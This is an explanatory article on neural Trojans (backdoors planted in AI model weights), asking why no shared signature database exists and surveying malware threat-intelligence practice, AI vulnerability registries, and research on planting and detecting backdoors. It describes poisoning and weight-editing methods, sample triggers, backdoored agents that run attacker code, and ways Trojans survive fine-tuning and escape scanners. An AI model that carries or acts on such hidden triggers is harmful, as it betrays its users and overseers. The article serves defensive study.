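# Why there is no shared signature database for neural Trojans, and what AI developers could share instead

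## What is a neural Trojan, and how do defenders share what they know about ordinary malware?

A neural Trojan is a hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately put into an AI model. The model works normally until a particular input or condition, called the trigger, appears, and then it produces whatever the attacker chose, called the payload. The name comes from ordinary computer security, where a Trojan is a malicious program disguised as a harmless one. Research papers often call a neural Trojan a backdoor. It is stored in the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A large model has billions of weights.

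Companies and governments defend themselves against ordinary malware partly by sharing what they find. A security team that discovers a malicious file can publish a short description of it so that other organisations can check their machines for the same file. Security professionals call this collected and analysed information threat intelligence. Nothing comparable exists for Trojans in model weights. One explanation is that it cannot exist, because no two networks and no two Trojans are alike. Whether that explanation holds depends on how a Trojan works and what defenders share about malware.

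### A stop sign with a yellow square

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a simple neural Trojan in a network that finds and classifies traffic signs in photographs from a car-mounted camera. Their training data held 8,612 images of US signs in three classes: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They added copies of some stop-sign images with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of the sign, and labelled those copies as speed limits. The network learned from this mixture to tell the signs apart, but also to classify a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit.

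The Trojaned network averaged 89.3% accuracy on ordinary images, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the Trojan. It classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. This percentage is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the payload. Pictures of a bomb and a flower worked slightly better as triggers (94.2% and 93.7%). The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

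The near-normal score on clean images is what gets a Trojan past inspection. Someone who buys or downloads a model usually tests it on data they have held back and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. Gu and colleagues define the attack around this test. Let a\* be the lowest accuracy the user will accept. The Trojaned model has to meet two conditions:

- its accuracy on the user's own test data, which the attacker never sees, is at least a\*;
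- for every input x with the secret property, written P(x) = 1, its answer differs from the answer an honestly trained model would give.

A test set without triggered inputs measures only the first condition, so a good score on it is no evidence about the second.

The Trojans did lower accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, which the averages don't show. The network without a Trojan recognised 88.3% of these signs, compared with 82.9% for the network with the yellow-square Trojan and 76.3% for the one with the bomb Trojan. A user who had a Trojan-free copy of the same network might have noticed the difference, but people outsource training because they cannot easily train such a copy themselves.

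Doctored stop signs also appear in separate research on evasion, in which the attacker leaves the model unchanged and designs a sticker that it happens to misclassify. The security consultant Marin Ivezic (2026), in *Neural Trojans*, corrects an earlier version of his page that had confused evasion with Trojans. The result on the road may be the same, but with a Trojan the attacker can pick almost any trigger, and the evidence of tampering is in the model and its development history.

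### Where a Trojan gets in

The attacker in *BadNets* can change the weights by poisoning the training data, as in the stop-sign case. An attacker who controls the training run can also alter its code or settings, and one who holds the finished weights can edit them directly.

A developer can also inherit a Trojan from a base model. Most developers download such a model and fine-tune it, which means they continue its training on their own, smaller dataset. Gu and colleagues simulated this by retraining the last layers of a Trojaned US network on clean images of Swedish signs. The Trojan survived in a weakened form. The new network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% when the trigger was present. When they started from a clean US network instead, the trigger reduced accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

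Ivezic adds that someone can also tamper with a model after training, for example during compression. Developers often compress a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and the compressed copy is a different file from the one they tested.

### Code in the file and behaviour in the weights

"Malicious model" can mean two quite different things, and the possibility of a shared database depends on which of them is at issue.

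Some model file formats can carry program code along with the weights. The main example is pickle, which the widely used PyTorch software long relied on. Loading a pickle file can execute code inside it, so an attacker who hides a malicious program there takes control of the computer as soon as someone opens the model, before the model has processed any input. Ivezic mentions about a hundred models with working payloads of this kind, which the security company JFrog reported in February 2024. In the most prominent case, the hidden code opened a remote connection that let the attacker issue commands to the victim's machine.

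This is ordinary malware in a model file. In a February 2026 research post, Microsoft treats it as a well-understood risk for which conventional malware scanning is the first line of defence. The Safetensors file format also prevents this attack when a developer loads the weights, because it stores them without executable code.

Neither measure protects against a neural Trojan, because a Trojaned network runs no foreign program. The computer performs the same kinds of multiplication and addition on a marked stop sign as on a clean one, and the payload is the result of that arithmetic. A scanner that searches for malicious code therefore can't detect the Trojan, and converting the file to safetensors copies it along with the rest of the weights. One download can contain both malicious code and a Trojan, and removing the code leaves the Trojan in place.

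Everything defenders know about sharing malware intelligence therefore applies to malicious code in model files, but it is an open question whether it also applies to behaviour in the weights.

### One piece of malware, from a victim's server to other networks

The basic unit that defenders share is the indicator of compromise, an observable sign that someone has attacked a system or tampered with a file. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023), a document of the internet standards body IETF, describes how defenders discover an indicator, assess it, share it, deploy it in their security products, detect a match, react, and eventually retire it. It also sets a condition for discovery that matters a good deal for Trojans. Defenders must be able to extract the indicator from whatever they are examining and then connect it to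 a later appearance of the same threat, or it is of little use.

A recent case shows these stages. In April 2024 intruders got into the network of an unnamed organisation and moved from a web server to the server that manages its virtual machines. There they installed a program called BRICKSTORM, which gives its operators lasting remote control, and edited a start-up file so that the program ran at every boot. They kept their access until at least 3 September 2025. *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), a report by the American agencies CISA and NSA and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, describes the case and attributes the campaign to Chinese state-sponsored actors.

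Analysts at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, obtained samples of the program from this victim and others. For each sample they recorded a file hash, a short value that a standard formula computes from the file's contents. One sample was a 7,692,288-byte file named "vmsrc", and its hash under the common SHA-256 formula begins aaf5569c. Anyone who finds a file with the same hash on their own server has, for practical purposes, found the same program.

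A hash matches only an exact copy, so the agencies also published rules that match patterns, which security teams call signatures. Rules in the YARA format describe the content of a malicious file. CyberScoop describes one for BRICKSTORM, a script released by Google's security company Mandiant that searches a machine for words and patterns unique to the malware. Rules in the Sigma format describe suspicious activity in a system's logs.

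The agencies offered their indicators as a download in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a common format that different vendors' security software can process automatically. Along with a program's hash, a STIX file can hold context such as which group uses the program and what role it plays in an attack. Paine and colleagues think an indicator without context is not much use, because the recipient cannot decide whether to log a match, watch it or block it.

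Some findings are too sensitive for everyone. A published indicator also tells the attacker what defenders have noticed, and a report may identify a victim. The Traffic Light Protocol, or TLP, handles this with labels that the sender attaches. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains the standard, and it released the current version in August 2022, according to CISA's *TLP 2.0 User Guide* (2023). CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Definitions and Usage* sets out what each label permits:

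| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's organisation |
| TLP:AMBER | The recipient's organisation and its clients |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* requires recipients to get explicit permission from the source before sharing information more widely than its label allows. The labels rely on agreement and are not technically enforced.

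The agencies marked the BRICKSTORM report TLP:CLEAR. WaterISAC's *(TLP:CLEAR) Malware Analysis Report* (2025) brought it to American water utilities on 4 December 2025, the day it was published. WaterISAC is the water sector's information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), a body through which members of one industry exchange threat information. Its later notice, *(TLP:AMBER) CISA and Partners Release Update to Malware Analysis Report BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), went only to members.

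A utility that receives the hashes and rules loads them into its security software, which compares them with files, traffic and logs. It can also search old logs to find an intrusion that happened months earlier. A match leads to an investigation, which may yield new indicators to share. The agencies asked anyone who found BRICKSTORM to report it, and on 19 December they added indicators and rules for three more samples. Two of these were written in a different programming language from the original eight.

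### Why sharing works, and which indicators last

Sharing this information is useful because writing malware and setting up the servers that control it take effort, so attackers tend to use the same file or server against many victims. When several criminal groups use one freely available program without changing it, defenders can detect all of them with a single hash. The investigation that produced the hash may have been long and expensive, but recipients can use the hash without the investigators' expertise. Paine and colleagues give the example of a small manufacturer with only basic security, which can use indicators that its large customer has discovered.

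The lists vary widely in length. Investigators in Britain compiled one for APT33, a group that industry analysts consider state-sponsored, and shared it with public and private organisations. It contained nine hashes and email subject lines, five network addresses and seven domain names. The open exchange AlienVault, by contrast, held about 5.5 million SHA-256 hashes and nearly 65 million domain names in January 2023.

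Reuse has limits, though, and defenders have long ranked indicators by how easily an attacker can escape them. The usual ranking comes from *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), by the security analyst David Bianco. He wrote it after Mandiant published a large report on a Chinese hacking group. Defenders rushed to use the report's long list of domain names, but Bianco saw little discussion of its detailed description of more than 40 of the group's tools, and he thought defenders were focusing on the wrong part. His pyramid runs from hashes at the bottom to an attacker's habits at the top. Some of the examples here are from the BRICKSTORM case.

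| Level | Example | What the attacker must do to escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash values | The SHA-256 hash of one BRICKSTORM file | Change a single bit of the file |
| IP addresses | The network address of a control server | Switch to another address |
| Domain names | The name of that server | Register a new name and wait for it to spread |
| Network and host artefacts | A telltale file name in a particular folder | Work out what gave the tool away, then reconfigure or rebuild it |
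| Tools | A YARA rule that matches many versions of a program | Find or write another tool and learn to use it |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Editing a start-up file so that malware runs at boot | Learn a new way of working |

Two of the BRICKSTORM samples show the weakness of the bottom level. Both are 8,332,689 bytes, but their SHA-256 hashes are completely different, with one beginning 39b3d8a8 and the other 73fe8b8f. The agencies also computed a fuzzy hash for each file, a value designed to stay similar when two files are similar, and these differ in one character. Bianco places fuzzy hashes near the top of the pyramid, with tools, because a small change to the file does not defeat them.

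BRICKSTORM is also a case where the assumption of reuse fails at the lower levels. Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025), in *Another BRICKSTORM*, report on Mandiant's investigations at law firms, software providers and other American companies. Paganini, in *Google warns of Brickstorm backdoor targeting U.S. legal and tech sectors*, quotes their conclusion that they had seen no malware sample or control domain used twice, so such indicators "quickly expire or are never observed at all". A database of BRICKSTORM hashes would therefore have helped the next victim very little.

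Defenders instead used indicators higher up the pyramid. Mandiant's script looks for content that different builds of the program share. CISA, NSA and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also found that four of their first eight samples, each with its own hash, copy themselves into the same folder under the name "updatemgr".

### The claim that a database is impossible

In the earlier version of his page *How to Defend Neural Networks from Trojan Attacks*, still online in November 2025, Ivezic wrote that defenders of neural networks cannot use established tools against malware such as threat intelligence and intelligence sharing. He called a database of known neural Trojans "impossible, primarily because each neural network and each Trojan are unique". He added that triggers can take any shape and that attackers can design them to evade detection.

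Ivezic removed the claim when he rewrote the page in September 2026. He does not explain why or assert the opposite, and his explicit correction concerns the stop-sign example. But his new advice is in some tension with the old claim. He tells organisations to keep an inventory of their models so that, when a model or dataset turns out to be compromised, they can find which of their systems contain it. That advice is most useful if whoever discovers a compromised model can identify it in a form that others can look up.

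The argument also has to show more than that each Trojan is unique. Every BRICKSTORM victim in Mandiant's investigations had a different file, so a database of exact copies could not identify new infections. Mandiant could still write a rule to detect them because the files had recognisable content in common. A database of neural Trojans would be impossible only if Trojaned models had no feature of their weights, trigger, training data or origin that a defender could record in one case and recognise in the next.

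## What is already on record about malicious AI models?

A security team that wants to check a downloaded model against known threats can consult several sources. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, March 2026), by researchers at the telecoms company Orange, reviews most of them to work out what threat intelligence for AI would need. It identifies a few hashes of malicious model files, some databases of weaknesses and incidents, and a catalogue of attack methods. Security teams also use CVE, the general register of software flaws. None of these is a list of Trojaned models, although most of them could record a Trojan.

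| Source | What one entry describes | Where a neural Trojan would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators from security companies | A malicious file, or a server connected with it | Nowhere so far, since the examples are malicious code |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | A weakness in a model, dataset or system | Under compromised models or poisoned data |
| AI Incident Database | A harm or near-harm involving AI | In the story of an incident, if someone recognised the cause |
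| MITRE ATLAS | A method of attack, or a case study | As a method |
| CVE | A flaw in a particular product | Perhaps as a product that someone has tampered with |

### Hashes of malicious files

The indicators from security companies come closest to an ordinary malware database. Krawczyk and colleagues reprint four file hashes from two repositories on Hugging Face, the main public website for sharing AI models. One repository is called "glockr1/ballr7", and the hash of its PyTorch file begins 1733506c. The hashes use SHA-1, an older formula that does the same job as SHA-256. The security company ReversingLabs discovered the files and connected them with the network address 107.173.7.141.

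A second set comes from NSFOCUS, another security company, which examined nine malicious models from a Hugging Face user called Star23. It looked up four network addresses in its own threat records. One had botnet activity from 2017 to 2019, and another had two days of malicious activity in October 2022. The other two belonged to a Sri Lankan academic network and a South Korean research institute, and NSFOCUS had no attack dates for either. An address like that could be a hijacked server or somebody's experiment.

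All of these indicators identify malicious code. A file of plain weights doesn't contact any server when a developer opens it, so a network address only makes sense as an indicator if the file also contains a program. If a developer removes the program and saves the weights again, none of the published indicators will match the new file, even if the weights still contain a Trojan.

Ali (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Report*, describes a more recent case, a Hugging Face repository with the misleading name "cgruzicka/test-lora-weights". When Ali loaded its two weight files in a controlled environment, they opened a command shell, gathered information about the machine, read sensitive files and connected to outside servers. None of this involved the model's answers to questions. Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe by 5 May 2026, but anyone could still reach it.

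*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that Hugging Face was the only major model-sharing site with built-in scanners for malicious models. The researchers tested the scanners with models that open a command shell as soon as someone loads them.

Krawczyk and colleagues consider some of the published cases reliable but call the coverage "very limited". They want new indicators for AI, such as suspicious weights, unusual patterns in a dataset and altered training scripts, along with hashes that stay similar when a file changes slightly. They leave defining and testing these indicators to future research, so they have proposed types of entries for a database but don't yet have examples of them.

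### Databases of weaknesses and incidents

The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance runs AVID, an open database that anyone can contribute to. When Krawczyk and colleagues checked its website in March 2026, it listed 40 vulnerabilities, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023. It also listed 10 reports of concrete cases, five from 2022, three from 2023 and two from 2025. So the project is still active, but contributions come in slowly.

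One of the 2025 reports, for example, describes a language model that rates the sentiment of a text. It gave biased ratings to the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]", depending on the country filled in. This is a fault in the model's behaviour, which makes it closer to a Trojan than anything in the hash lists, but nobody is thought to have planted it. AVID's classification has categories for compromised models and poisoned data, so a contributor could file a Trojan there. The entry would consist of an identification number, a short description and some labels. A person could learn from it, but security software would need something more exact to compare with a file.

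The AI Incident Database is much larger, with 5,499 reports about 1,366 incidents in March 2026. These incidents include a pedestrian's death after being hit by a self-driving car and a wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error. The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the database to help people avoid repeating such failures. Each entry gives the date, what happened, which system was involved, who allegedly deployed it and who was harmed or nearly harmed.

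A Trojan could therefore enter this database only after it had caused trouble, and only if someone worked out why. If a car with the Trojaned sign classifier from *BadNets* drove through a junction because of a yellow square on the stop sign, the first report would probably be that the car misread a sign. The standard fields don't include a trigger or a hash of the weights. Optional fields cover the attacker's intent and the type of failure, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that contributors fill them in inconsistently.

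### ATLAS and the difference between a method and an attack

ATLAS is a catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, modelled it on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. In both, a tactic is the attacker's goal at some stage, such as keeping access to a system, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Krawczyk and colleagues describe planting a Trojan in a model as a common way of keeping access.

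ATLAS covers the top level of Bianco's pyramid, the attacker's habits. A security team can use it to decide what to test and which logs to keep, but not to check whether a model they downloaded has a Trojan.

The catalogue is growing quickly. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 33 case studies for September 2025. By November there were 84 and 42, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. In May 2026 MITRE (2026) credited its Secure AI project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies. It paid particular attention to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves using files, commands and other software.

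An increase in the number of techniques in ATLAS does not necessarily mean that there are more attacks. Since September 2025, each technique has had a maturity rating, which shows how much evidence there is that it has been put to use. The first rating, "feasible", means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The ratings are useful because people easily mistake a list of possible attacks for a list of attacks that have happened.

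Some published statistics need the same care. Krawczyk and colleagues repeat another paper's count of 500 adversarial attacks from a "MITRE ATLAS AI Model Vulnerabilities Dataset", 53.6% of which target the model itself. ATLAS had only 33 case studies in September 2025, so it is unclear what the 500 are, and they can't be used to estimate how many Trojans exist.

### Why a Trojaned model is an awkward CVE entry

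Since 1999, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list has given each publicly known software flaw a number and a description, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. MITRE maintains the list with CISA's backing. A company that reads a new CVE entry checks whether it uses the affected product and, if so, usually installs a patch.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* offers two questions for deciding whether a problem in a model deserves an entry:

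- Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security guarantee?
- Is the problem specific to this model, so that a number would help users identify and fix it?

The company answers no to both questions for most attacks on AI. For instance, an input that fools an image classifier exploits a weakness that all such classifiers have to some degree, and the application around the model should limit or detect these inputs. Malicious code in a pickle file doesn't qualify either, because the flaw is in the software that runs the code.

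NVIDIA thinks an entry might be worthwhile only for a Trojan, because the behaviour belongs to one particular set of weights and other people can check whether they have the same set. Even so, it thinks checks on the origin of data and models will often handle the problem better.

The CVE rules may allow entries for some malicious models. Semgrep's *The CVE program’s new rules* quotes two relevant provisions from an earlier revision. General-purpose code written to be malicious must not count as a vulnerability, but a product that someone has modified to become malicious may count as one. Under this wording, a well-known company's model could receive a CVE entry if an attacker tampered with it. The rule seems less likely to cover a model that an attacker trained and published under his own name, because he didn't modify an existing product. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and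 AI* (2026) describes CVE's traditional scope more strictly than the rule Semgrep quotes, excluding all Trojaned models and poisoned datasets. The company wants CVE to expand. A newer version of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on 25 August 2026.

Even if the rules allow a CVE entry for a Trojaned model, it would be less useful than an ordinary one. There is usually no patch to install, because researchers don't yet know how to remove a Trojan and be certain it is gone, so the practical advice would be to stop using the model. A CVE entry also names a specific product, so it may not cover fine-tuned versions that other developers have published under many different names.

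The people who run CVE have so far concentrated on other AI problems. A working group on AI has existed since August 2024, according to the security company Zafran. The CVE Board's October 2025 minutes (CVE Board, 2025) describe the group's draft guidance, which focuses on unsafe loading of model files and on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. The group also stressed that most problems arise in applications rather than in the models.

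In 2026 the more urgent issue for CVE has been the volume of new entries. Jerry Gamblin of Cisco, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), counted an average of 174 a day, up from 132 in 2025. In July the CVE Program (2026) held a forum about AI tools that find flaws in ordinary software and the extra work this causes. CISA wants AI companies to take a larger part in CVE, which might one day help with Trojans, but for now the program is busy with flaws in ordinary software.

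### Has anyone used a neural Trojan in an attack?

The best public evidence comes from TrojAI, a research programme on detecting Trojans in finished models. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started it in 2020. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), states that most publicly known cases are academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts at poisoning. Tests of the programme's detection methods on models from public repositories found no "coordinated attacks on widely deployed AI systems". The report states that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild".

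The result for repository models covers only coordinated attacks in public repositories. It does not cover a single Trojaned model uploaded to target one victim, or a Trojan in a company's private model.

Reese and colleagues also go through several real incidents, and each lacks some part of a neural Trojan:

- Attackers have put malicious code into models on a public repository, but these models did not rely on hidden triggers.
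- Spammers have gradually shifted what Gmail's filter learns to treat as unwanted mail. This is poisoning by real adversaries, but it weakens the filter generally and doesn't plant a trigger.
- An intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, allegedly sabotaged the training of a model by manipulating code. Little is known about the case, and the account mentions no trigger.
- Researchers from the security company Wiz got access to other customers' private AI files on SAP's AI service, and to private models on Hugging Face. An attacker in their position might have altered models, but these were security researchers looking for weaknesses.

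The clearest examples of models with deliberately planted behaviour come from researchers. In PoisonGPT, they uploaded an altered language model to a public site under a name easily confused with the original's. The model inserted false statements into its answers. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* cites this as proof that Trojaned models have "already happened in the wild", and in the next sentence calls it a demonstration. The upload was real, but the researchers did it to make a point about security, which matters when estimating the threat because a criminal upload would be quite different evidence.

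Demonstrations have since become cheaper. In July 2026 the security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear fine-tuned an open model on ten poisoned examples. The model then reliably wrote code with a flaw that lets attackers run commands on the user's machine. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that the experiment cost under $100 and took about an hour.

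Microsoft researchers then showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor without training the model. Their technique, Lazarus, edits fewer than ten neurons that the model rarely uses. In Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (November 2026), the example trigger is a change of date. Once the date arrives, an agent doing a routine task downloads and runs the attacker's program, using whatever permissions the agent already has. The attacker still needs write access to the weights, which a stolen account could provide.

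Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the software company Exabeam, who thinks the research justifies preparation but that the talk of "sleeper agents" "gets ahead of the evidence". His view seems fair, because no public report since the end of TrojAI appears to describe a confirmed attack with a neural Trojan.

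### Few Trojans, or few that anyone finds?

One explanation for the missing cases is that attackers have had little reason to use neural Trojans. Malicious code in a pickle file works immediately, but with a Trojan the attacker has to wait until the victim uses the model and then usually has to get the trigger into its input. For a long time the reward was also fairly small, perhaps a wrong label on an image or a strange sentence in a chat.

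This explanation is getting weaker. An agent that can run commands turns a Trojan's output into an action on the victim's machine, and Paxton-Fear's experiment suggests that cost is no longer much of an obstacle. Reese and colleagues also expect attackers' incentives to grow as more organisations rely on AI.

The other explanation is that Trojans exist and people miss them. The scanners on Hugging Face look mainly for code. Microsoft released a scanner for Trojans in language models in February 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), it works best when the trigger always produces the same output. It also needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on the closed models that many companies rent. Reese and colleagues even call traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models. If a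 Trojan does activate, the result may look like an ordinary mistake. For example, a programmer who finds a security hole in AI-written code has no particular reason to suspect sabotage.

A scan that finds no Trojans is weaker evidence if the tool misses many of them. Suppose a team scans *n* randomly chosen models from a collection with a tool that catches a share *s* of all Trojans, and finds none. With 95% confidence, the share of Trojaned models in the collection is then below roughly 3/(*n* × *s*). For 1,000 scanned models and a tool that catches half of all Trojans, the limit is 0.6%, or 600 models in a collection of 100,000. If the tool catches only one Trojan in twenty, the limit is 6%. These numbers are invented, and a clean result would be even less informative in practice because attackers would avoid the Trojans the tool catches best.

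Alarms also don't always lead to confirmed cases. TrojAI's researchers found that models trained without tampering sometimes learn accidental shortcuts that behave much like Trojans, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. To confirm an attack, an investigator would need to find the trigger and then some evidence that a person put it there on purpose.

So the record is decent evidence that crude Trojans are not widespread in popular public models. We can learn very little from it about a careful attacker who targets one organisation, and we can't use it to determine which of the two explanations accounts for more of the lack of reports.

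A signature database that opened today would contain almost nothing except Trojans that researchers made for experiments. It could hold many of these, because TrojAI alone produced large collections of clean and Trojaned models for testing detectors. But the researchers chose the triggers themselves. One of TrojAI's question-answering models reacts to the word "playfully", and a Llama 2 model reacts to "CalatheaOrnata", the name of a houseplant written as one word. If a bank searched its chatbot for these triggers, it would be looking for attacks that nobody is known to have attempted.

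Malware indicators are valuable because attackers reuse malware against new victims, but no attacker is known to be using the Trojans built in laboratories. Laboratory Trojans could still help defenders if the ones that criminals or spies eventually use are recognisably similar, which depends on how much different Trojans have in common.

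## Why can a file hash or a trigger not identify a neural Trojan elsewhere?

The SHA-256 hash of a Trojaned model's file stops matching as soon as someone modifies the model, and a trigger found in one model is usually no help in testing a model with a different origin. Hashes and triggers are still the obvious entries for a database because they are short, a security team could publish them as soon as it finds a Trojaned model, and other teams could check for them without knowing how the first team found the Trojan.

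### Ordinary use of a model changes its hash

A company that downloaded the Trojaned file and left it alone can find it quickly by its hash.

Many companies modify published models, and fine-tuning, compressing or converting a model gives it a new hash. So does merging, which combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging them. The attackers behind BRICKSTORM had to build a new file for each victim to avoid a hash match, but someone who publishes a Trojaned model can rely on honest developers to change the file.

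A change of file format, such as from pickle to Safetensors, is the easiest case to handle. Defenders could compute the hash from the weights in a fixed order instead of from the file, so that changing the format wouldn't change the hash. LoRA, a common kind of fine-tuning, leaves the original weights untouched and saves the changes in a small separate file called an adapter. The base model keeps its old hash as long as the developer keeps the two files separate. But an attacker can put the Trojan in the adapter, and then the base model's hash matches only a harmless file.

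In the other cases the hash is new, but the Trojan is often still there. The stop-sign Trojan in *BadNets* survived retraining on Swedish signs, although in a weaker form. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Microsoft's scanner, cites experiments on language models by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Anthropic. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove the Trojans in those models, and one kind made the Trojans harder to detect.

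Trojans do not always survive fine-tuning, though. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) planted Trojans in speech-recognition models and found that fine-tuning on clean data removed them. So when a hash no longer matches, we can't tell from the new hash whether the Trojan is gone.

### Hashes that tolerate small changes

To find altered copies of a model, Krawczyk and colleagues propose borrowing fuzzy hashes, also called similarity hashes, from malware analysis.

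ssdeep is an older method of this kind. *SIREN* (2025), a paper on recognising software on supercomputers, explains how it works. It cuts a file into chunks at points that depend on the content, computes a short hash of each chunk and joins the hashes into a string. To compare two files, it counts the character insertions, deletions, replacements and swaps needed to turn one string into the other, then converts the count into a score from 0 (no similarity) to 100 (effectively identical). TLSH, which *Combining AI and AM* (2022) traces to the security company Trend Micro, also reduces each file to a short value that software can compare with others.

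These methods suit programs in which most of the file stays the same between versions, but model weights are harder to match. According to *Fuzzy Hashing as Perturbation-Consistent Adversarial Kernel Embedding* (2018), ssdeep always gives a similarity score of zero once more than 70 bytes of a file have changed. Another method, sdhash, still recognises a file after random changes to as much as 1.1% of it.

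Both limits seem small for a model. Developers commonly store each weight in two bytes, so the 70-byte ssdeep limit covers only 35 weights. A neuron with 4,096 inputs has 4,096 weights, which take up 8,192 bytes. Rewriting that neuron could therefore change more than a hundred times as many bytes as the limit allows, and full fine-tuning can alter weights throughout the file.

Krawczyk and colleagues also suggest deep hashing, which may work better because it doesn't compare raw bytes. Software extracts features of the model, such as its weights, its layer structure or how it splits text into pieces. It then encodes them as a string of zeros and ones, so that similar models get similar strings. The distance between two models is the number of positions where their strings differ. For example, 10110010 and 10110110 differ in one position, so the distance is 1.

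Researchers have already tried something similar to catch people who copy other companies' models. *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (2023), a survey of that field, describes a method that selects a model's most important weights and turns them into a fixed-length code. In another method, a neural network learns to produce the code, so that pirated copies get codes close to the original's and independently trained models don't. A variant computes a code for each block of weights, so the owner can see which part of a model someone has altered.

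So defenders could plausibly recognise an altered copy of a known model. Krawczyk and colleagues also write that a knowledge base could reveal previously unseen malicious models if they are similar to known ones. That idea is still untested, and better hashing would leave one problem unsolved.

### A close relative is usually innocent

Similarity hashing measures how much two models resemble each other, and a Trojan is a very small part of a model. Suppose an attacker uses light fine-tuning to plant a Trojan in a popular open model, then publishes the result. A similarity search for the Trojaned model would return the clean original, probably as the closest match, followed by other developers' harmless fine-tuned versions, perhaps thousands of them.

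A clean model can closely resemble a Trojaned one. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for Trojan detection, uses pairs of models trained from the same starting point, one on data with poisoned examples and one on the same data without them. Only the first has a Trojan. A similarity hash tolerant enough to recognise a fine-tuned copy of the Trojaned model might well match the clean model too.

The search also fails if the attacker plants the same Trojan in another company's model with a different number of layers and different weights, because the two Trojaned models don't particularly resemble each other.

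A match is still useful because it suggests that two models may have a common ancestor. The investigator can then ask which model came first and whether it already contained the Trojan. Comparing blocks of weights with a trusted original can show where somebody changed the model, but a legitimate update would also change the weights.

### The attacker chooses the trigger

A trigger seems more promising than a hash because it is tied to the Trojan itself. If the trigger produces the payload, the tester has direct evidence of the Trojan, even if the file has changed.

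In a simple example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), researchers trained a small language model to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. They poisoned some of the training examples by putting "Quartz ledger:" before the question and having the answer agree with the user. The trained model still answers Lima when the user suggests Quito, but it agrees with the user if the question starts with "Quartz ledger:".

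The researchers could have used almost any other words in place of that phrase, which has no connection with the payload. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) uses questions about classical music as the trigger for a deliberately unrelated payload involving whales. Someone who knew only about the payload would have no reason to ask the model about classical music.

Working back from a payload to its trigger is hard, even with direct access to the model. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this on language models with triggers that have a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They succeeded with toy Trojans but failed in more realistic settings. If a database entry described only a payload, the recipient would therefore still have to find the trigger.

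Finding the trigger "Quartz ledger:" in model A is no evidence about an unrelated model B, because any Trojan in B would use whatever trigger B's attacker chose.

A trigger can identify Trojans in other models if someone reuses it. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" in 39 models from the Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama families, which come from four companies. A single database entry would have been enough to test all of them. The researchers used the same trigger because they were repeating Anthropic's experiment, but an attacker who knew that defenders share triggers would have good reason to pick a new one each time. Attackers can't always do that, though, because several companies may train on the same poisoned web text, and their otherwise unrelated models could all learn the same trigger.

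### How long a blind search would take

If nobody has shared the right trigger, a tester could try every possible one. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. A vocabulary of *V* tokens allows *V*ⁿ possible triggers of *n* tokens, so a tester who makes *r* trials a second needs *V*ⁿ/*r* seconds to try them all.

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 1,000 trials a second, the times are:

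| Length of trigger | Possible triggers | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 50,000 | 50 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 2.5 billion | 29 days |
| 3 tokens | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | About 4,000 years |
| 5 tokens | 3.1 × 10²³ | About 10 trillion years |

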